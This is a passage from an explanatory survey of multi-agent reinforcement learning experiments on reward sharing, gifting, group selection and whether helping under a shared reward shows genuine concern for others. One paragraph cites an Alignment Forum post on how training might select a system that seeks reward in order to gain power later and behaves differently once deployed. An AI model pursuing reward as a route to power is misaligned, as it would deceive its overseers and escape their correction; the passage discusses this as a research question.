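An experimenter can also let agents pass reward to one another without changing any agent's reward formula. In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) gave ten agents in Harvest a "gifting beam". Firing it split one point of reward among the agents within range. In the "zero-sum" version, the giver lost a point. In two other versions, the gift came out of a separate budget, so the giver's own reward didn't fall.

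Here, the giver's reward does not include the other agent's payoff. The gift adds to the receiver's reward, and the giver gains only if the receiver later does something useful for the giver. Even partial sharing would not easily make zero-sum gifts worthwhile for the giver. The giver loses exactly what the others gain, so b = c and the two-agent threshold for sharing is 0.5.

Agents that could give zero-sum gifts avoided the long collapse in apple harvests that the other groups went through, and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes earlier. Lupu and Precup note that agents giving such gifts fit a biological definition of altruism, because they accept a loss so that another can gain. But the rate of gifting fell towards zero as the agents learned.

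Many of the early gifts were not learned behaviour either, because the training method makes agents act at random much of the time at first. They sometimes fired the gifting beam by accident and lost a point. Each agent could also fire a second beam, with the same range, that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. Lupu and Precup think the agents learned to use it early partly to get rid of anyone who might receive an accidental gift. That skill later helped the agents keep the number of harvesters down, so part of the benefit of gifting seems to have come from agents learning to avoid it. Lupu and Precup also found signs that gifts had encouraged restraint, since the agents became greedy more slowly even when the researchers switched both beams off.

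Agents can also negotiate over how to divide a reward, as self-interested language-model agents do in *Shapley-Coop* (2025). In one combat game, four agents agreed that one of them would draw the enemy's attacks while the others cast fireballs. After the fight, they agreed on shares of the reward based on each agent's contribution, and the largest share, 28%, went to an agent credited with healing. If agents can expect such a division, protecting a teammate earns them part of the reward.

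### How much sharing a game needs

In a simple game, the threshold can be calculated from b and c. In Cleanup or Harvest, these values can't be determined directly, because the effect of an action such as cleaning depends on what everyone else does for hundreds of steps. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the threshold by experiment. Its "self-interest level" is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while the group still cooperates fully. This corresponds to 1 − w, where w is the smallest sharing weight that is enough for full cooperation.

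They used three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of test games for groups of learning agents. The method has two stages:

1. Train the agents on their own rewards, starting with a single player and adding others one at a time. This gives them every chance to settle into selfish habits.
2. Continue training while raising the sharing weight in steps, and find the smallest weight at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best total at any weight.

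They repeated this with five random seeds and trained for 9,000 episodes at each stage. Near the threshold, the mean total rewards for groups of seven agents were:

| Sharing weight w | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 208 | 295 | 540 | 510 | 524 | – |
| Clean Up | – | 3,646 | 4,173 | 4,613 | 4,289 | 4,313 |

In Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest, the total nearly doubled between w = 0.67 and w = 0.71. Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up.

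A sharing weight of 0.71 is less generous than it sounds, because it is split among six other agents. Each agent still counts its own apple about two and a half times as much as an apple eaten by any one of the others. Full pooling, which counts everyone's apples equally, would need a weight of 6/7, or about 0.86.

The estimate for Clean Up depends on the cut-off for statistical significance. The total at w = 0.71 counted as worse than the best because its p-value was 0.06 and the researchers used a cut-off of 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, both games would have had the same self-interest level. Willis and colleagues say that more seeds or longer training might change the figures slightly.

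In recordings of Clean Up from before any sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start and left as soon as apples appeared. After training with sharing, one of them cleaned full-time and ate no apples. At w = 0.75, such a cleaner gets 0.125 for each apple another agent eats and would get 0.25 for eating one itself. Full-time cleaning therefore increases the cleaner's reward if it produces more than two extra apples for the others for each one the cleaner gives up.

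In the third environment, Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards instead lowered the group's total reward slightly, even though the game appears to pit selfishness against generosity. Its five agents can eat red mushrooms, which give the eater 1 point; green ones, which give 2 points split among everyone; or blue ones, which give 3 points split among everyone except the eater.

Willis and colleagues tested mixtures of more and less cooperative agents and found that the game was not a social dilemma by their definition, because the total score was highest with one defector. Eating a green mushroom makes more green ones grow, and the others later eat those and share the points. A purely self-interested agent therefore does better in the long run by eating green, although the standard algorithm learned to do this only when the researchers added players gradually. Eating green mushrooms looks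 public-spirited, but it requires no reward sharing beyond what is already built into the game.

### Estimating what others get

All the weighted schemes above require the training code to give each agent the others' rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this requirement. During training, each agent sees what the others observe and do, but not their rewards. It fits a model of its own reward from its own experience, then applies that model to the others' experiences to estimate the reward it would have received in their place. If the agents value things alike, these estimates approximate the others' actual rewards.

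The researchers put the estimates into formulas like those already described, such as inequity aversion or a bonus for the other agents' average outcome. Some versions add the result to the agent's reward. Others use it only to change the number that multiplies each policy update, so an action gets credit when other agents do better than expected.

Their simplest test was Escape Room. With five agents, at least three have to pull a lever, losing 1 point each, and every agent waiting at the door then gets 10. If two agents are already pulling, a third loses 1 point by joining them and gives the two at the door 20 between them. Under the sharing formula, the third agent gains from pulling once w is above 1/6. Agents with no social term never learned to pull the lever, because pulling benefits only other agents. The best agents with estimated rewards reached the optimum of 17 points per episode,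 as did agents that saw the true rewards.

In Clean Up, the most productive group used true rewards and a bonus for the others' average reward. It collected 1,530 apples, but its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest got nothing. A group with inequity aversion based on estimates collected about 12% fewer apples, and its five agents split the cleaning and the apples about equally.

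That group's estimates also included the future value of each agent's position. Mohamed and colleagues think this is why the group did better than agents whose inequity aversion was based on true rewards. Judged by true rewards alone, an agent that has just eaten looks much better off than one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. When agents could see only part of the map, including future value made the group collapse.

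The estimates worked less well in Commons Harvest, where agents with access to the true rewards produced more. When two of the five agents in Clean Up valued apples twice as highly as the rest, the estimates no longer matched what those agents received. The poorest agent was still better off under this method than with true rewards.

Mohamed and colleagues relate the method to two parts of human empathy: working out how someone else is doing, and wanting to do something about it. Their agents learn only the first part. The researchers supplied the second through the social term, choosing its form and tuning its weights for each game and group size. After training, each agent acts on its own observations and no longer uses the estimates of how others are doing.

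### What "social preference" claims

In the weighted schemes, the designers wrote a term for other agents' payoffs into the reward. They decided which payoffs to count and in what form, and often tried several weights and kept the best. When agents with this term cooperate and otherwise identical agents without it do not, the experiment is good evidence of the term's effect. It is not evidence that the agents learned to care about one another, though the phrase "social preference" can give that impression. Whether maximising such a reward makes an agent an altruist is a separate question.

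The researchers mostly claim only the first of these. Wei and colleagues say they designed a utility function, and Willis and colleagues present reward exchange as a way to measure and resolve dilemmas. Hughes and colleagues make the difference explicit when they decline to use a fully pooled reward, even for comparison, because it "assumes away the problem of emergent altruism on the individual level". They describe inequity aversion as a bias built into each agent and study the cooperation that emerges from it in the group.

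Agents can discover that cooperation for themselves. Nobody told Hughes and colleagues' agents that two of the five should clean, or told one of Willis and colleagues' agents to give up apples altogether. The reward formulas contain no term for cleaning. The agents learned a way of earning reward under those formulas that the designers could not have predicted from the equations alone.

The wording in these papers is sometimes looser than their claims. Peysakhovich and Lerer write of making agents "care about the rewards of their partners", and Hughes and colleagues refer to "our guilty agents". Both papers define these words with a formula, but a reader who sees them without the formula could easily take them as a finding about motives.

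Hughes and colleagues also leave open whether inequity aversion could evolve in reinforcement-learning agents. In that case, the researchers would not choose the weight on other agents' payoffs, but they would still choose the rule that decides which agents get copied.

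## How can selection between groups favour helping when rewards are individual?

Helping can spread even when every agent learns from its own task payoff, if the experimenter copies agents from the groups that do best. This copying happens outside the learning algorithm, so someone who reads the reward function and finds no reward sharing can still miss why the agents help.

### Population-based training

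Population-based training means training many agents at once, copying the successful ones with small changes and discarding the others. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it as a way to tune hyperparameters, the settings that control how a network learns, such as its learning rate. Their reinforcement-learning experiments used populations of 10 to 80 agents. One version worked like this:

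1. Each agent starts with its own network weights and hyperparameters and trains by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Every one to ten million steps, the code scores the agent by its average reward over the last ten episodes and ranks it against the others.
3. If the agent is in the bottom 20%, the code overwrites its weights and hyperparameters with those of an agent drawn at random from the top 20%.
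4. The code multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

The score in step 2 can differ from what the agents learn from. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with two learners, each adjusting two numbers. The score is highest, at 1.2, when both numbers are zero, but one learner's objective includes only the first number and the other's only the second. Working alone, each learner ends with a score of about 0.4. When the lower-scoring learner regularly copies the other's numbers and slightly changes its own direction, they reach the maximum.

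With group-level selection, the code in step 2 keeps or copies agents according to their group's score. An agent may then learn only from its own pellets, while its teammates' pellets help decide whether the code copies or overwrites it.

### Two groups of four

In a simple example, two groups have four agents each, and every agent starts with 10 points. A contributor gives up 2 points to produce 4, which the group splits equally, so each member, including the contributor, gets 1. Three agents contribute in group A and one in group B.

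| | Each contributor | Each non-contributor | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A (three contributors)** | 11 | 13 | 11.5 |
| **Group B (one contributor)** | 9 | 11 | 10.5 |

Contributing lowers an agent's own payoff by a net 1 point whatever the others do, so an agent that learns from its own payoff will learn to stop. Copying successful individuals also reduces contributing. Across both groups, non-contributors average 11.5 points and contributors 10.5. If the code replaces the lowest scorer (group B's contributor) with a copy of the highest (group A's non-contributor), the share of contributors falls from 50% to 37.5%.

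Copying whole groups has the opposite effect. Group A has the higher mean reward, and if the code replaces group B with a copy of group A, six of the eight agents (75%) are contributors, even though the contributors in group A earned less than its non-contributor.

After this copying, both groups have three contributors and the same mean, so copying one over the other again would change nothing. Reshuffling the agents between the groups can make the means differ again. If four of the six contributors land in one group and two in the other, the group means are 12 and 11, and copying the group with the higher mean over the other makes every agent a contributor.

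*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) shows how selection within one small group can undermine cooperation among language models. The models play a collective-risk dilemma, in which players risk losing what they have kept if their contributions miss a common target. When the population was a single group of players, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least relative to the others in its group. When the risk of loss was 0.9, groups produced by selection reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups of randomly chosen models.

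In populations of at least seven or eight agents, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead. Selection still acted on individuals, but each model now also had competitors outside its own group, so doing better than its neighbours gave it less of an advantage. The winner could change when the researchers weakened selection or removed a candidate model.

### The Price equation

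An equation by the population geneticist George Price separates the two opposing effects in the example. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) notes that studies of group selection often expand the equation recursively, which means applying it to the groups and then again to the members of each group. Its algorithmic examples of multilevel selection include methods that clone a strong agent to replace a weaker one. For groups of equal size and exact copies, the expanded equation is:

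f̄ · Δx̄ = Cov(f_g, x_g) + E_g[ Cov(f_i, x_i) ]

Here xᵢ is 1 if agent i contributes and 0 otherwise, so the average x̄ is the share of contributors, and Δx̄ is the change in that share after copying. Agent i leaves fᵢ copies, and f̄ is the average number of copies over all agents. A subscript g marks the average of x or f within one group.

The first term on the right is the between-group change, which is positive when groups with more contributors leave more copies per member. The second term is the within-group change, averaged over the groups. It is negative when contributors leave fewer copies than non-contributors in the same group.

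Suppose the code copies agents in proportion to their points, so points can stand in for f. The between-group term is then 0.125 and the within-group term is −0.375. Dividing their sum, −0.25, by the mean of 11 points gives a change of about −0.023. The share of contributors therefore falls from 50% to 47.7%, even though the group with more contributors did better.

If the code copies group A whole, each member of group A leaves two copies and each member of group B leaves none. Contributors and non-contributors in the same group then leave the same number of copies, so the within-group term is zero. The between-group term is 0.25 and f̄ is 1, which gives the rise from 50% to 75%.

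### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton approached the same problem through relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, a helping trait can spread when

r · b > c

where c is what helping costs the helper in reproductive success, b is what others gain, and r is the relatedness between them. Relatedness can be measured here as how much likelier a contributor is than a non-contributor to have contributors as groupmates.

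In the example, a contributor loses 1 point after getting back its share (c = 1), and the other three members gain 3 between them (b = 3). On average, half of a contributor's groupmates are contributors, and so are half of a non-contributor's, so r is zero. Then rb − c is −1, which equals the contributors' average of 10.5 minus the non-contributors' average of 11.5. If all four contributors were in one group, r would be 1 and rb − c would be 2, because contributors would have 12 points each and non-contributors 10.

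The Price equation gives the same answers, but biologists disagree about what this means. Some regard kin selection and group selection as two descriptions of one process, because in both, helping spreads when its benefits go mostly to other helpers. Others object that matching totals do not show what caused the change. Sober and Wilson, for instance, defend selection between groups as a real cause of evolution. The causal question is easier to answer in agent training, because the code shows whether the experimenter copied individuals or groups.

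Hamilton's rule can also be written into a reward. Inclusive fitness is an individual's own reproductive success plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each agent a fixed string of numbers as its "genes". An agent's training reward was its own payoff plus each other agent's payoff multiplied by the fraction of genes the two shared. Agents with the genes 1111 and 1110 match in three of four places, so each would count three quarters of the other's payoff.

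For two agents with similarity h, this is the same, apart from the overall scale, as reward sharing with a weight of h/(1 + h). Helping raises the reward when hb > c, which is Hamilton's rule with genetic similarity as relatedness.

In the first experiment, 64 agents, one for each possible string of six two-valued genes, played prisoner's dilemmas with one another. Each agent could recognise its opponents but not see their genes. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them was above c/b. Without the added payoffs, they all defected.

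In the second experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart, so they had to treat them all alike. The researchers placed agents with identical genes in the same community and varied the number of links between communities. Cooperation was more common when these links were rare and when helping brought a large benefit relative to what the helper gave up. Some cooperation also appeared without the inclusive reward.

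The genes in both experiments did not evolve and only set the weights in the reward, so the match with Hamilton's rule mainly confirms that the agents learned to maximise the reward the researchers wrote. Rosseau and colleagues plan to add reproduction and mutation in a survival game, where they expect alliances that do not follow team lines. For example, one type of agent might share 60% of its genes with each of two other types and cooperate with both, while those two share only 20% with each other and fight.

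### Evolving a reward for helping

Selection between groups has a further problem when agents keep learning. The full Price equation also has a term for differences between an agent and its copies, which is zero only if the copies stay exact. In the two-group game, copied contributors that kept learning from their own payoff would stop contributing. Selection between groups would have to restore contributors faster than learning removed them. An experimenter can avoid this by selecting something that learning doesn't change, such as the reward function.

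In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) did this in the river-cleaning game Cleanup and the apple-picking game Harvest. They trained a population of 50 agents, with five playing together in each 1,000-step episode. Agents could fine one another under the same rules as in Hughes and colleagues' experiments.

Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and a small reward network, which added an "intrinsic reward" to its own payoff:

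training reward = own task payoff + v₁n₁ + v₂n₂

Here n₁ and n₂ are the outputs of two units, each of which takes a weighted sum of all five agents' recent rewards, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. The record of recent rewards fades by 2.5% each step, so an apple counts half as much after about 27 steps. Reinforcement learning changed the policy network during an agent's lifetime, while only evolution changed the reward network.

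Wang and colleagues compared two ways of evolving the reward networks. In individual evolution, each agent had its own reward network, and the code copied agents according to their own returns. In shared evolution, the reward networks formed a separate population. All five players in an episode used the same reward network, and the code scored that network by the group's total return. The code still scored each policy network by its own player's return.

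They also compared two ways of choosing who played together. Random matching drew players from the whole population. Assortative matching ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and put those with similar ranks in the same game. Agents ranked as more cooperative the more steps they had spent cleaning in Cleanup, or the further their returns fell below the group's average in Harvest.

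| Reward network | Matching | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Total return near 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest |
| None | Assortative | No improvement |
| Individual | Random | No improvement in Cleanup, moderate improvement in Harvest |
| Individual | Assortative | Very high returns in both games |
| Shared | Random | Similarly high returns in both games |

The 400 points in Harvest are roughly what a group gets when everyone takes apples as fast as possible. Assortative matching made no difference without a reward network, probably because agents that learned only from their own apples had no lasting tendency to cooperate that selection could act on. When agents had individual reward networks, assortative matching meant that cooperation mostly benefited other cooperators, as Hamilton's rule requires.

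Shared evolution worked even though players were not matched by cooperativeness. All five players had the same reward network, so a selfish network could not gain an advantage over a more generous one in the same game. In terms of the Price equation, reward networks did not vary within groups, so there was no within-group selection on them. The groups did as well as agents with the hand-designed inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues.

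However, the shared condition differed from the individual one both in giving the players a common reward network and in scoring that network by the group's return. No condition tested either change alone, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. The code also still chose which policies to copy by individual return, which could favour agents that left the cleaning to others. The agents cooperated anyway, perhaps because every policy kept learning from the shared reward network after the copying.

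In another version, the reward networks used predictions of each agent's future reward instead of its recent reward. This version generally performed worse and was less stable, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the agents having to learn good predictions before the reward network could be useful. In Harvest, these agents also fined one another more often and shared the apples less equally.

The evolved weights differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of v₁ and v₂ ended near zero. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that Cleanup needed only a simple reward, which an agent received when other agents were rewarded. In Harvest, the two weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to keep others from taking too many apples.

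Both successful methods needed information that agents may not have in other settings. The reward networks received every player's exact reward, and assortative matching relied on an honest measure of cooperativeness. Wang and colleagues point out that shared evolution is not a standard case of multilevel selection, because the policies were repeatedly paired with different reward networks.

### Capture the flag

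An earlier system evolved its agents' internal rewards based on team results. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents on Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to take each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins.

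Agents that learned only from winning and losing learned nothing, because a single result had to guide thousands of actions. The researchers therefore gave each agent an internal reward with a separate value for each of 13 events. Three of these were a teammate's successes: capturing a flag, picking one up and returning one. Reinforcement learning maximised the internal reward, while selection favoured agents whose teams won:

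1. From the results of training matches, the code estimated how often a team made up only of one agent would beat a team made up only of another.
2. If the difference was large enough, the losing agent took over the better agent's policy, internal rewards and hyperparameters.
3. Each copied reward value then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%.
4. The agent trained for at least 1,000 games before the code changed its values again.

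Both teammates received the same match result, so an agent could not improve its selection score by doing better than its teammate. Helping a teammate score could count in an agent's favour as much as scoring did, if it led to as many wins.

The researchers tested the agents in a tournament with 40 people. Teams of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans. During training, the internal reward for picking up a flag fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opposing team both doubled. Agents defended their home base more often towards the end of training, which fits the larger penalty. They often followed a teammate midway through training, but later mostly stopped.

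Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) described their *Capture the Flag* result in *Science* as the emergence of "complex cooperative agents". But the designers, rather than selection, made all three rewards for a teammate's success positive at the start. Changing a positive value by 20% up or down can never make it negative, so selection could make a teammate's capture more or less rewarding, but could not turn it into a penalty. Wang and colleagues' method was less restrictive because it changed reward-network weights by adding or subtracting 0.1, which can change their sign.

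### What selection can build

When rewards are pooled, the experimenter decides that a teammate's pellet counts towards an agent's training reward. Under group-level selection, the experimenter can specify only that groups with more pellets get copied, without specifying what makes their agents help. Selection may produce a new inner reward that makes them help. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, this reward shaped every policy update during an agent's lifetime, and the agent's network received the reward's latest value as an input. An agent that helps because of such a reward does not need to represent its group's score or its own chance of being copied.

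A trait that is altruistic in the evolutionary sense, because it spread by helping groups, might include a real concern for others. But different inner rewards can produce the same group score. Agents in Cleanup could keep the apples growing because they were rewarded when others ate, when the river was clean, or when they used the cleaning tool. Selection by the number of apples would favour these agents equally if they cleaned equally well. Wang and colleagues' reward networks took only the agents' rewards as inputs, so even before evolution began, the design ruled out rewarding a clean river directly.

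Group-level selection can also prevent a shared resource from collapsing without producing generosity. *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven, 2026) modelled groups whose members could either take in resources in a way that benefited the group or redistribute existing resources, with one member's gain being another's loss. Redistribution increased over the generations, although group-level selection did not directly optimise it. The results suggest that groups avoided exhausting their common resource because members differed in how they used the two routes.

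*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* is a theoretical study of when selection on individuals favours a preference about others over a fixed habit. In the games it studies, each player's action affects the other's payoff. Some players give weight to the other player's payoff when choosing an action, and some always take the same action. If working out the best action reduces a player's fitness even slightly, selection in a single game favours a fixed action, the one that self-interested players would settle on.

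Across several games, a separate habit for each can be more demanding than one general preference. In the paper's simulations, preferences about others won if these demands and players' effects on each other were large enough. These preferences could be altruistic or spiteful, depending on whether players' actions mostly helped or harmed other players. The paper suggests that reinforcement-learning agents trained together may also develop such preferences, to the extent that their tasks fit the model.

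If working out an action does not reduce a player's payoff, players with a fixed habit can enter a population of altruists by always doing what the altruists do. Both types receive the same payoffs, so selection by payoff favours neither the habit nor the altruistic preference, and an observer who sees only that game cannot tell them apart.

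## Why can helping under a shared reward not show that an agent cares about others?

When A opens the door for B under a shared reward, it does not follow that A cares about B. The argument is:

1. Both agents trained on their combined pellets, so opening the door raised A's training reward from six to nine.
2. A learner with no concern for B would therefore learn to open the door too.
3. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is likelier under that hypothesis than under its rivals.
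4. So the fact that A opens the door does not support the hypothesis that A cares about B.

The argument also covers partial sharing above the threshold, and group-level selection if helping made the code likelier to copy A's policy.

Anyone with the training code can check whether helping raised the reward. The argument does not apply to acts of help that lowered it.

The one-parameter policy in the worked update learned to help, although a single number is too little to represent B. But agents often don't learn to help even when helping would increase their reward, as most didn't in Malenfant and Richards's key task. If an agent with no concern for others would probably fail at such a task, one that succeeded might seem to have something the others lacked.

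The agents that succeeded at the key task had extra information about their own last action, which gave them no reason to care about a partner. Success at a hard task would be evidence that an agent cares about its partner only if caring explained the success better than an easier learning problem or a lucky random seed did.

### Four explanations for one open door

At least four explanations predict that A will open the door:

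| Explanation | What A pursues | Why A opens the door |
|---|---|---|
| **Own reward** | A high training reward for itself | It expects nine instead of six |
| **Team score** | A high pellet total, whether or not A gets a reward for it | The total rises by three |
| **Concern for the partner** | B's good, for B's own sake | B gets five more pellets |
| **Learned habit** | Possibly nothing | In training, high rewards followed when A stood on the switch |

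During training, the team score and A's own reward are the same number, so pursuing either one leads to the same choices. The aims still differ, because an agent that pursues its own reward has no reason to open the door once B's pellets stop counting towards that reward.

An agent that pursues only the team score does not care about B either. If a third agent could eat the five pellets instead of B, the total would be the same, so the agent would have no preference about which of them ate. An agent that acts from habit may have no aim at all and simply tend to stand on the switch in situations that resemble training.

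*clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a similar ambiguity in the motives of AI systems generally. Training could select a system that seeks reward for its own sake, one that seeks reward to gain power later, or a "kludge" that pursues a collection of proxies for reward. If training has a single best behaviour, all three will produce it, but they may behave very differently once people start using the system. Seeking reward to gain power would be a fifth explanation for A's help. It is far-fetched for a small network in a grid world, but it shows that the four explanations in the table are not the only possible ones.

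### How much the observation can change

Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which an observation should change someone's confidence in a hypothesis. Suppose the observer considers only two explanations and, before watching, gives concern for B a probability of 10% and pursuit of own reward 90%. Under the shared reward, A opens the door with 95% probability on either explanation. Once A has opened it, the probability of concern is

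(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.10

The 0.95 cancels out, so the observer should be exactly as confident as before, even after watching A do the same thing a thousand times.

Now suppose that B's pellets do not count towards A's reward. If A cares about B, it still helps with 80% probability. If it pursues its own reward, it helps with only 5% probability, perhaps by mistake. When A helps in this situation, the probability of concern becomes

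(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64

The ratio of 80 to 5 multiplies the odds that the agent cares about others by 16, from 1:9 to 16:9, which raises the probability from 10% to 64%.

The 64% also depends on leaving out the other two explanations. An agent that pursues the team score, or that has a habit of standing on the switch, might also help 80% of the time when rewards are not pooled. If the observer initially assigns a probability of 10% to concern, 60% to own reward, 10% to the team score and 20% to habit, the same observation raises the probability of concern to only about 23%.

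Helping under a shared reward can even raise the probability of concern without favouring it over reward pursuit. Suppose there is a 30% chance that A never learned to use the switch, in which case it steps on it by accident 5% of the time. There is a 10% chance that A acts out of concern and a 60% chance that it pursues its own reward, and in either case, as before, it helps with 95% probability. When A opens the door, the probability of concern rises to 14% and that of own reward to 84%. Both rise because A has probably learned to use the switch, but own reward is still six times as likely as concern. "Support" in this argument therefore always means support for one explanation over a particular rival.

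Some statisticians and philosophers think evidence is always comparative in this way, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* calls likelihoodism. On this view, a statistician should ask only whether the evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and only where objective likelihoods can answer that question.

A standard objection to the comparative view of evidence uses a pack of cards. Someone draws the ace of diamonds from a shuffled deck. This is 52 times as likely if every card is an ace of diamonds as if the deck is normal, so it seems to be strong evidence of a trick deck. But any other card would have been equally strong evidence of a different trick deck. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) criticises the comparative view and discusses the statistician Richard Royall's reply that the objection confuses evidence with belief.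 The draw can strongly favour the trick deck and still leave it improbable, because hardly anyone believed in it beforehand.

As with the trick deck, an observer can suppose that A has an overriding wish to stand on that particular switch at that particular moment, which would make the act certain. This is a good reason to doubt that a higher likelihood alone makes a hypothesis credible. But the argument about A assumes only that support requires a higher likelihood, and the trick deck is not a counterexample to that.

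Observers can infer motives well when different motives lead to different behaviour. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports 98–100% accuracy in inferring the motivations of language-model agents that acted out predetermined profiles. A wealth-driven agent, for example, consistently put resources first. The agents' belief systems were more ambiguous, because different beliefs could lead to the same action. Similarly, concern for B and pursuit of the reward can lead to the same action as long as the reward is shared.

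### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The two explanations above illustrate a general result. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They found that a large set of reward functions usually fits the same policy, a problem they called "degeneracy".

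The opening case already has several. Opening the door is an optimal choice under every row of this table:

| If A were maximising | A opens the door | A does not |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents' pellets | 9 | 6 |
| B's pellets | 8 | 3 |
| Minus its own pellets | −1 | −3 |
| A point for standing on the switch | 1 | 0 |
| A constant zero | 0 | 0 |

Someone who saw only the open door could conclude that A values the team's reward, B's reward alone, going without reward itself, or the switches themselves. A reward function that is always zero is also consistent with any behaviour.

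Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. In the table, this gap is largest when the reward is B's pellets, so a simple use of the rule would lead the observer to choose that reward, even though A actually trained on the shared one.

More observations of the same kind do not remove the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. One source of ambiguity is potential-based shaping, which adds this term to the reward for each step from state s to state s′:

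γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here φ is any function that gives each state a number. Let φ be 10 in the room with the switch and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. An agent that enters the room gets an extra 9 points, but if it leaves on the next step, it loses 10, which discounting reduces to 9. The bonus and the penalty cancel, so an agent that seems to value being in the room for its own sake can behave exactly like one that does not.

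Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study what an observer can learn from a group. They give each agent an "intrinsic" reward of its own and an altruism level λ:

effective reward = own intrinsic reward + λ × the others' average intrinsic reward

This is reward sharing with a weight of λ/(1 + λ), apart from the overall scale. A λ of zero is pure self-interest, and a negative λ makes an agent gain when others lose. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that even an observer who knows every agent's λ and watches one group play in equilibrium can identify the intrinsic rewards only up to shaping terms like the one above. Watching the same agents in several groups can narrow the possibilities much further.

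Even an observer who recovered λ perfectly would not know A's motive. For two agents trained on a summed reward, the correct value is λ = 1, which the model classes as altruistic. But the experimenter already knew this value from the training code. It reflects how B's pellets counted toward A's reward, and it is compatible with all four explanations.

An agent's world model, its internal account of how its environment works, is another unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends this kind of analysis from rewards to world models. A might stand on the switch because its network wrongly predicts that food will appear on its own side of the wall. A would then appear to be helping B while trying to get food for itself.

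Some researchers measure how goal-directed an agent is by how well a proposed utility function predicts its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites an argument that such methods work less well when goals are coarse or underspecified, and when several agents interact. Both problems arise in the door world, since "more pellets for the team" and "more pellets for B" predict A's choice equally well.

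### Is an agent that maximises the sum simply an altruist?

Perhaps A's inner workings do not matter. An agent that maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs gives B's pellets as much weight as its own, and someone could say that altruism is no more than this. Villin and Dimitrakakis's model fits this view. When all n agents in a group have λ = n − 1, they have the same effective reward, so a team of thorough altruists and a team with a shared reward are mathematically identical.

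The objection is correct if "altruist" describes only behaviour. In that sense, A is an altruist, just as a mother bear is when she risks her life for her cubs (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and we can say so without inferring anything about A's motives. The dispute is over whether we can infer from A's behaviour that it is motivated by concern for others.

A salesperson whose commission depends on the whole office's sales is in A's position. She earns more by passing a customer to a colleague who is more likely to close the deal, so her colleagues would not take that help on its own as a sign that she cares about them. She may well care about them, and the commission does not show otherwise.

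It also matters how an agent represents the one it helps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* describes a man, John, who sees somebody with burning hair and wants to help him, without realising that he is looking into a mirror. If that desire is ultimate, it concerns another person as far as John is aware, even though the hair is his own. A's case could be the reverse, because B is another agent but A's network may represent it only as something at a door that increases the reward.

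A would also destroy two of B's pellets to collect three for itself, but this is weak evidence that A doesn't care about B. A utilitarian who cared equally about everyone might make the same trade if pellets were all that mattered.

A stronger version of the objection supposes that an agent gives weight to its partner's good with new partners, in unfamiliar situations, and when it gets no reward for doing so. Some philosophers would say that this is enough to make it an altruist. Even if they are right, the evidence would be the whole pattern of behaviour. Helping under a shared reward is only one part of that pattern, and the rival explanations also predict it.

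### Reward as a target and reward as a shaping force

All the agents so far learned through reward, but that does not mean they pursue it. In slides on what reward corresponds to in people, the philosopher de Font Reaulx distinguishes two requirements for reward. It should provide signals for learning, and it should be what the agent is trying to achieve. A number can work well as a learning signal without being the agent's goal.

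In the worked update, the result of +1 only scaled a change in θ, and nothing in the calculation told A to want reward. In a larger network, the same kind of update strengthens whatever computations led to the action. Suppose that, just before A stepped on the switch, its network computed one of the following:

- that stepping on the switch raises A's reward
- that B is short of food and the switch will help it
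- that a figure stands at the door, which is the usual cue for the switch

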